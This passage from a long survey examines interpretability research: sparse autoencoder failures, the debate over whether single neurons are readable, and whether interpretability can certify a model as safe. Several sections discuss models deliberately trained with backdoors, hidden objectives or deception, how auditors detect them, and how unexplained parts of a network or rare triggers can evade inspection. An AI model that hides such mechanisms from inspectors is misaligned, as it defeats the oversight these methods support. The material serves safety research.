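A larger dictionary may split existing items into more specific ones as well as add missing ones. For example, an item for punctuation might become separate items for commas, brackets and question marks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions in an SAE's dictionary and found that it could break them into further parts. If splitting continues as dictionaries grow, no dictionary size is a natural stopping point, and the number of features in a model depends on how finely one chooses to divide them.

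### A test with known features

Researchers can test SAEs against known features by generating artificial activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 dictionary items and aimed for the correct number of active ones, though researchers don't know either number for a real model.

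When all the features were equally common, three of the designs reproduced about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. A feature counted as found if some item had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. By this measure, BatchTopK, one of the three, found only three of the 3,200 features, but TopK found 99.9% of them. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs failed because of how they searched.

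In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs now reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The widely quoted figure of 9% leaves out TopK, which did best but still missed more than half the features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

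The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike features in real text. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder. This is plausible, though language models might also have structure that makes some features easier to find.

### Random baselines

The most common evidence for SAEs is that their features are easy to interpret. To measure this automatically, researchers have a language model describe the texts on which a feature is active, then test whether the description predicts where the feature is active in other texts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to SAEs trained on Pythia models whose weights they had randomized. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the scores were similar to those for the trained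 models.

SAEs trained on random networks can score this highly because the networks' activations still depend on which token they receive. An SAE can therefore learn items that respond to particular words, and these items are very easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's representation with fresh random noise every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect, which is that items became more abstract and less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not of random ones.

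Averaging scores over items can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a few uninterpretable items do all the reconstruction, while thousands of others each respond to one specific pair of words. The average score would be high even though the dictionary explained almost nothing. They recommend weighting each item's score by how often the item is active.

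Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder at random values, so chance determined which inputs activated each dictionary item most strongly. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline started with random decoder directions and let training move each one only while its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or higher.

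The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single item, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. But these SAEs could still learn a great deal, so calling their dictionaries random is misleading. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. The model in the main experiments has 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. Turning it 37 degrees towards that feature raises the cosine to about 0.6.

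The fully frozen baselines are a better test of what random directions can do, and they did worse on most measures. They reproduced about 60% of the variance in activations, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and scored around 0.6 on editing facts. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of items had interpretability scores above 0.7. When a single item was used to detect a concept, though, an SAE with a frozen decoder did as well as a fully trained one, and both scored 0.70. Among more than 70,000 items, a few are likely to match a given concept by chance.

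These comparisons show that SAEs do learn something and that standard benchmarks measure it poorly. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

### When rewording changes the explanation

Anyone who uses a dictionary to monitor a model needs its explanations to stay similar when the input is slightly reworded. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this for SAEs and for transcoders, which are similar networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. They compared the 20 most active items before and after rewording a sentence, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 have 14 items in common, the index is 14/26, or 0.54.

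The table gives the average across layers when they replaced one word with a synonym, and when a language model rephrased the sentence:

| Model | SAE, one word | SAE, rephrased | Transcoder, one word | Transcoder, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
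| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | Not tested | Not tested |

Replacing one word with a synonym therefore left roughly 11 to 18 of the top 20 items in place, and rephrasing left about 5 to 14. These figures are upper limits, because a more thorough search might find rewordings that change more.

A good dictionary should show some of this change. An item for the word "big" ought to stop responding when "large" replaces it, and a supposed synonym can alter a sentence's meaning. A dictionary that always showed the same items would score a perfect 1 but be useless. The underlying model may also be unstable, as Ladner and Althoff acknowledge. They report that one-word replacements changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

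They therefore also measured accuracy. For each sentence, they defined a region of activation space around its reworded versions and used a neural network verifier to find a guaranteed limit on the SAE's reconstruction error anywhere in that region. For GPT-2, the errors were substantial in every layer and tended to be larger in later ones. They retrained an SAE for one layer to keep its worst error in such regions small. This lowered the guaranteed limit by about 90% and left the SAE with 81% fewer active items.

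The remedy made the SAE much more accurate but hardly more stable. The verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 items would remain after rewording, which Ladner and Althoff attribute to the model's own fragility. The guarantees also apply to one layer at a time. Chaining them across the whole model would require larger regions, about five times as large for the layer they retrained.

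### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the negative results concern tasks for which SAEs are badly suited. In the probing and steering tests, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and usually had labelled examples of it, which a linear probe needs. Researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, but an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without labels. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to look for unexpected biases in a model, for instance, or for unknown factors that predict a patient's health.

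DeepMind's experiment supports this explanation of why SAEs performed worse than probes. When Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE latents best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, they found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts in their original data included questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the SAE probably helped improve the linear probe that outperformed it.

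Other methods can make discoveries too, however. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE dictionary item that distinguished AI-written from human text in one dataset by responding mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. The researchers found the same flaw in the dataset with an ordinary linear probe, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. SAEs could still have an advantage when a dataset has several such flaws, because a probe combines them in one direction while a dictionary can list them separately.

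Evidence from laboratory audits is similarly mixed. Anthropic ran an "auditing game" in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. The teams' tools included SAEs, but Marks says that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline, and concludes that the task was easier without interpretability than researchers had realised. Searching the training data may not work if an outside auditor has no access to it or if no passage reveals the problem. The case for SAEs would be stronger if they succeeded in such an audit where simpler methods failed.

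Marks also points to a use of SAEs that does not fit the division between known and unknown concepts. Suppose a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies has learned to rely on gender. A researcher may know this but be unable to train a probe for gender alone, because they have no examples that separate gender from occupation. With an SAE, the researcher can read the descriptions of the features the classifier uses and remove those about gender. This worked in an experiment, although deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. The idea remains promising for concepts that have no obvious vocabulary, such as a model's intention to mislead.

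### Faults in the tools and faults in the objective

Some of these failures look fixable. Better labels improve detection, and training on suitable data helps with chat prompts. Smith and colleagues also corrected a flaw in a common sparsity penalty. The penalty limits the average number of active items but not how often each one is active, so it is the same whether two items are each active on a quarter of tokens or one is active on half and the other never is. As a result, many SAEs contain items that are active very often and seem to have no specific meaning. Adding a term that grows with the square of each item's frequency removed most of these items, with only a small loss of accuracy.

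Fixing individual flaws has not yet made SAEs much more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on their probing tasks. The newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The SAE training objective also causes faults such as absorption, in which a specific item partly replaces a more general one. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two directions of length one at right angles, both present at strength 1 when it processes "lion". An SAE with a separate item for each direction needs coefficients of 1 and 1, so its sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the "lion" item instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the whole activation with a single coefficient of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "starts with L" item that is inactive for "lion".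 Similarly, an item for deception could be inactive for a particular kind of deception that has its own item.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own, which helps keep general features general. This is evidence that absorption is not inevitable for every kind of dictionary, but removing it requires changing the training objective.

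Rare features are a harder problem because leaving one out adds little to an SAE's error. The added error is roughly the feature's squared strength multiplied by how often it occurs. In the uneven test by Korznikov and colleagues, the most common features could occur in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000, so omitting one of the rarest would add some 20,000 times less error. An SAE can usually reduce its error more by describing common features in greater detail. If a backdoor responds only to a phrase that never occurs in the SAE's training data, representing it does nothing to improve the training objective.

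The standard objective also doesn't measure how the model uses an activation. It rewards an SAE for reproducing large variations that later layers don't use, and hardly penalises it for losing a small signal that changes the output. In 2024, Braun and colleagues proposed training dictionaries for their effect on the model's output instead. This addresses the mismatch directly, but features that rarely affect the output would still contribute little to the objective, and a fixed set of directions would be no better at describing curved features. Problems like these have led some researchers to reconsider individual neurons as a starting point.

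## The reopened question of whether single neurons can be understood

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly because they had concluded that single neurons were too tangled to study directly. That conclusion began with a few neurons in one image classifier, and within a few years much of the field assumed it. In October 2026, one of the researchers who first studied those neurons argued that he and his colleagues had misinterpreted them.

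### How neurons came to look tangled

*Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, examined the classifier InceptionV1. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere in the network, a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons that otherwise detected dogs. The team thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, and called this superposition.

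In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used toy models to show that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions. This made superposition the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, but it did not show that InceptionV1 works this way. The features in the basic toy experiment occurred independently, whereas real concepts are often related. When concepts are related, a network with too few neurons can instead use one neuron for a broad category such as all cars, which is less of a problem for understanding single neurons.

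Two surveys of language models in 2023 made neurons look even less promising. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But a low score could mean either that a neuron has no simple description or that the method failed to find one.

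*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists other findings that turned researchers away from neurons. Descriptions of a neuron changed with the dataset, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and recalling a fact seemed to involve many neurons.

### The case that researchers misread the evidence

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames most of the apparent tangle on faulty architectures and weak tools. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in the answer. (OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.)

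He rejects the original interpretation of both InceptionV1 examples. No later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car, so he sees no reason to think the network represented a car there. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. He now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

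He got stronger evidence by retraining InceptionV1 with architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, while keeping the model's size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original model's neurons had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% of the retrained model's were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

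If neurons in InceptionV1's last layer mixed unrelated features because there were too few neurons, a network of the same size should still have mixed them. This is therefore good evidence against superposition as the explanation for that layer. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than an image classifier does.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role branches out during training like a tree. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

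A chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so a researcher could use this idea to explain away any mixture. Watching a neuron during training partly guards against this by showing whether the neuron went through the intermediate steps. Cammarata did this with the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and reports that they had expanded to related concepts. But even with a correct history of the "iy" neuron, an observer who saw it fire would not know which of its triggers was present.

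### Neurons with two signs

Many current language models use a type of neuron called SwiGLU, which multiplies two readings of the residual stream *h*:

activation = SiLU(w_gate · h) × (w_up · h)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. When the gate is open (w_gate · h is positive), the activation has the same sign as w_up · h. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector *w* to the residual stream, so a positive activation pushes the stream towards *w* and a negative one towards −*w*. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and describes the two separately. This is reasonable because the poles have opposite effects, but a pole is a simpler unit than a whole neuron. If a neuron has one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, both of its poles count as clean.

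In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

Other researchers had already begun to defend neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. Africa (2026) reports in *David Africa's Shortform* that Cammarata also found that SAEs mostly rediscovered existing neurons, which would mean that training a dictionary added little in those cases.

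### Goodfire's companion study

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They reasoned that neurons would be a poor unit of analysis if they rarely had an identifiable role, if their strong activations had no common description, or if descriptions could not predict when they fire.

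They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect.

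Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions in several tests:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of a removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable.
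- It wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is impressive, because a description that merely summarised familiar examples would be unlikely to produce a more extreme one. The 95% figure is less impressive, because telling a passage about the *Titanic* from a random passage is much easier than telling it from one about another ship. False alarms would also be common in ordinary use. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for every passage in which the neuron fires.

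The small rise in average loss is also compatible with large errors on rare inputs. If the average loss is 2 per token, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. Removing neurons could add 20 to the loss on one token in 1,000 and raise the average by only 0.02. On those tokens, the probability of the right token would fall by a factor of nearly 500 million. Tigges and colleagues do not claim that every neuron is simple, and describe some as "genuinely polysemantic".

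### Using neurons for safety work

Shone and Dunlap, both Anthropic fellows, reached similar conclusions by studying how neurons affect a model's output. They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, a technique that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description based on the inputs did not mention the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Output vectors also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are still distributed, since making the model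 get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can interpret them individually.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then compared neurons with trained tools. A Claude agent or a simple search chose the neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their J-lens readings, without any labelled examples. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

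The "John" neuron suggests one possible reason for the difference. Its output is consistent, which steering requires, but its firing does not show whether the text is about hacking or scripture. Linear probes, by contrast, were excellent at detection and poor at steering in AxBench.

Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, that researchers had deliberately trained into models. The method compares each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. Neurons suit this comparison because further training leaves them in place, while two separately trained SAEs may have different dictionaries. However, an outside auditor may not have the original model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge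 instead of removing it.

### How to count one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many of the weaker activations one examines. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 passages. The 100 that activate it most strongly are about the *Titanic*, the next 300 are about other voyages, and the last 600 are about steam engines. Someone who examines only the top 100 will find one topic, while someone who examines all 1,000 may find three or may group them as "travel in the age of steam".

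Cammarata argues that weak activations mostly add related topics, and that the tool makes some related jobs look unrelated. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* often fires because the next word will be "boat", which a tool that considers only earlier words would miss. These are good points about particular neurons, but an overall percentage is hard to interpret without a fixed rule for merging topics. Cammarata considers the exact score unimportant and says he included a rough number because early readers wanted one.

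*Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept were consistently polysemantic, with different concepts occupying different ranges of activation strength. If that pattern is common, studying only the strongest activations would understate how polysemantic neurons are. Tigges and colleagues reply in effect that strong activations matter most to the model, which is true on average but not necessarily for a rare behaviour. One of their own examples is a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

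Other methods still benefit from splitting or combining neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) separates the weights of a single neuron into several interpretable directions. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) builds features from groups of neurons that fire together, and these features steered models better than SAEs or difference-in-means. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

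### Unfamiliar text and larger models

A neuron's description may fit ordinary documents but fail on unusual ones. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests testing descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should predict behaviour better than reading the prompt does. It adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the results apply to their unpublished architectures, though testingthewaters expects at least some to transfer.

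Model size raises a different problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within each of the four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number grew sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in Granite, but the Granite models covered a much narrower range of sizes.

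The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 92.2%, which leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs to keep 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens, but inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in Goodfire's model.

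None of this refutes the claim that individual neurons are readable, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% estimate. But describing 286,000 neurons in ten words each would take nearly three million words for a single token. If most of those neurons have little to do with a particular behaviour, an explanation of that behaviour can be much shorter, as the circuits of Arora and colleagues show.

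### Naming neurons and explaining computation

Describing individual neurons also does not explain how they work together. Knowing that one neuron detects Colorado and another adds "Denver" does not explain how a model selects the fact needed to answer a question. Tigges and colleagues go beyond labelling by tracing the connections between neurons, but much of a transformer's computation happens in attention modules, which have no MLP neurons.

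*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that several prominent researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's broader optimism. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it leaves the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Potts's description of the essay as a hunch fits its predictions about whole networks better than the later experiments, which tested specific claims about neurons.

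### Which negative results would weaken

If most neurons turn out to be readable, the surveys of 2023 will seem to have failed mainly because of their methods. The problems of SAEs would also matter less, because two analysts of the same model would start from the same neurons, whatever random seed they used. A full set of neuron activations also reproduces an MLP's output exactly, though discarding weak activations would bring back some error.

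Readable neurons might also help justify a restriction on the alignment maps used in causal abstraction. If researchers had to match each variable to a group of neurons, they could not build the lookup tables in the proof by Sutter, Minder and colleagues. But this restriction could also exclude correct explanations, since Geiger and others found the variables in their pair-comparison network only after rotating its activations.

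Even if every MLP neuron had exactly one function, superposition would remain in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, each with its own output vector, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' contributions must overlap there. Curved features, such as the circle of weekdays that researchers found in the stream, would also still need more than one direction.

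Even if single neurons could be understood, the theorems about short explanations and feature attribution would be unaffected, because they concern a model's inputs and outputs and do not depend on assumptions about its neurons. The hardness results for circuits are already about circuits whose units are single neurons. In the network that Adolfi and colleagues built from a party's guest list, every neuron clearly represents either a person or a pair of acquaintances, but finding the smallest sufficient circuit is still NP-hard.

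## Whether interpretability can guarantee that a model is safe

Even a readable description of every neuron would not prove that a model is safe. In 2023, Chris Olah proposed a more ambitious goal, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as being able to claim that a model has no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly. Interpretability can already give evidence for or against such mechanisms, but nobody has used it to prove that a large model has none.

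### Evidence and guarantees

Suppose that one in ten models has a hidden dangerous tendency. An inspection detects it in 80% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5% of the models that don't. If the inspection raises an alarm, the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to 64%, and researchers can follow up with other tests. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability falls to 2.3%. To guarantee that a model is safe, an inspection would have to detect the tendency in every model that has it.

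In practice, nobody knows the detection rate. Researchers can measure it on models they have planted a problem in, such as the sleeper agents, but problems that arise on their own may be harder to find. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

### The argument from the unexplained remainder

The usual argument against guarantees has three premises and a conclusion:

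1. To certify that a model contains nothing dangerous, one must account for everything in it that could matter.
2. Present methods leave part of the model unexplained.
3. The unexplained part could contain the danger.
4. So present methods cannot certify that the model is safe.

Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he argued against this view in May 2025. He asked how much of a model researchers would have to understand to be sure they hadn't missed a circuit for deception, and whether 90%, 99% or even 99.99% would be enough. He expects that, without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will be highly reliable for superintelligent systems. He uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

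Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph, but the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. Compressing the model that much might preserve its general patterns, but it would lose the unusual cases, where risks often arise.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) criticises enumerative safety, the plan to list all of a model's features and check each one for danger. Segerie calls it "doomed from the start" and thinks it would fail even if the list were complete.

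### Explaining everything or limiting the rest

A network can sometimes be certified without accounting for everything in it. Suppose a network with a trillion weights sets the temperature of an oven, and its last step replaces any output above 200 degrees with 200. A one-line proof shows that the network never sets the oven above 200 degrees. The proof doesn't require explaining the weights, because the last step limits the output regardless of what they compute.

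This example also weakens the argument from terabytes and paragraphs. The complexity gap theorem rules out a perfect short account of everything a complex model does, but not a short proof that the model has one property. However, nobody has found an equivalent of the temperature cap for deception. The argument therefore still holds if we revise its first premise to say that one must either explain everything that could matter or prove a limit on its effects.

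Present methods almost certainly leave part of a model unexplained. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) reports that Anthropic, which he leads, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model. Finding the components involved in one task took months, and they performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Reading neurons directly also gives an incomplete explanation, because it does not show how they interact.

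Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend assuming that mechanistic interpretability will not succeed, arguing that its returns over a decade have been "roughly nonexistent". That judgement was harsh in 2025 and is harder to defend now that Shone and Dunlap have used neurons to find backdoors and other planted behaviours. Even so, finding a planted problem is much easier than proving that a model has no problems.

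### What the remainder could contain

The unexplained part of a network could contain something dangerous, since even a small part can detect a password and trigger a backdoor. This possibility is enough to prevent a guarantee of safety, but its likelihood affects how strong the evidence for safety is. Sustained deception seems to require many components working together, which might be hard to fit into a small unexplained part. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the cleaner part of a model and not in its long tail of special cases, but he says he can't be sure.

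Explaining the remainder might not be enough either. In Segerie's example, a feature that responds to guns may show only that the model can recognise a gun. Dangerous abilities such as hacking combine many features that are harmless individually. A model that has never had an opportunity to use a dangerous plan could also have no such plan yet for an inspector to find. Segerie quotes safety researcher Evan Hubinger's comparison to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. And if a model follows instructions from a book, its behaviour depends on the book's contents as well as the network's.

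These are good reasons not to rely on a list of features. They are weaker reasons to reject explanations of how features combine, although Segerie thinks Olah's plan repeats the same mistake with circuits. Certifying a model would require knowing how its mechanisms respond to new situations, which a list of features cannot show. Segerie has since said that calling audits for deception "out of reach" was a little too strong, but still considered them much simpler without interpretability.

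### The case for partial explanations

Amodei's goal is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power, but he does not promise a guarantee. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan again, as doctors do with MRI. In April 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5–10 years, and wrote that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He considers each advance useful because interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter".

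This position is compatible with the argument from the remainder, since a scan that misses some problems can still be useful. But Amodei also suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. That hope is closer to a guarantee, because missing even one jailbreak would be a failure.

Nanda also values partial explanations, though he expects less from them. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence, and described himself as a convert to linear probes, which are simple but work. To see why a portfolio helps, suppose the earlier example had a second inspection with the same error rates as the first, but independent errors. If both inspections find nothing, the probability of danger falls from 2.3% to 0.5%. It stays at 2.3% if the second inspection always gives the same result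 as the first. A mediocre method can therefore be valuable if it fails on different models than the other methods do. Nanda adds that people who dismiss tests of behaviour as unreliable often overlook equally fundamental problems with interpretability, so he wants the portfolio to include both.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* also objects that for almost any purpose, some other method probably works better. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to that post, points out that such a general critique must show that interpretability makes no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. The argument from the remainder cannot show this. Comparisons with simpler methods can provide evidence, but they have to be made separately for each task.

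Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a top-down approach called representation engineering, which identifies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the mechanism, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. It may be a better way to control models, but it leaves even more of the mechanism unexplained, so it does not guarantee that a model is safe either.

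### A proof about a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, show what a guarantee requires. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

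The researchers found that these models pick out the largest number in a list using an attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is one smaller, then copies the numbers it attends to. For the list 5, 61, 20, 63, the head gives about 92% of its attention to 63 and nearly all the rest to 61, so the model outputs 63.

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any model of this design, the result of the calculation is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular model's weights then gives a guaranteed minimum. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the amount of arithmetic in this calculation, and compared 102 strategies. Four of them show the trade-off between length and strength:

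| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two numbers, without a correction for shared inputs | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking every list requires no understanding of the model, but it quickly becomes impractical as the lists get longer. Increasing the length from four numbers to ten would require about 170 billion times as much arithmetic to check every list, but only about six times as much to check combinations of three.

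The proof that checks combinations of three relies on attention taking a weighted average. For the list 12, 30, 63, 45, it checks simpler lists such as 12, 12, 63, 45 and 30, 30, 63, 45, which contain only one number besides the largest and the last. If the model gets all the simpler lists right, it must also get the original right, because a mix of 12 and 30 cannot hurt the result more than the worse of the two would alone.

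To check only combinations of two, the proof has to treat parts of the model separately and use the worst case for each, even if those worst cases can't occur together. Suppose one part adds 10 to the right answer's score when some number is even and subtracts 10 when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. Their total effect is always zero, but adding the two worst cases gives −20. The correction moves the effects that depend on the shared number into the same part of the calculation, where they cancel. In the experiment, this doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

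Gross and colleagues call this approach "pessimal ablation". It replaces the unexplained activity with whatever would harm performance most, whereas ordinary ablation uses zero or an average. Proofs can therefore also test explanations. Among proofs that described a model's attention by a single pattern, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models whose attention fitted that pattern more closely.

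Even these guarantees are much weaker than a certificate of safety. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 800,000 lists, and any one of them could be a backdoor. The same method could be applied to the probability of a safe output, but ruling out every failure would require a bound that allows no exceptions. It would also require a formal definition of safety, and nobody has defined deception as precisely as one can define the largest of four numbers. Sharkey and colleagues think that verifying non-trivial properties of large, general systems requires an understanding well beyond what interpretability can currently provide.

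### Small errors that add up

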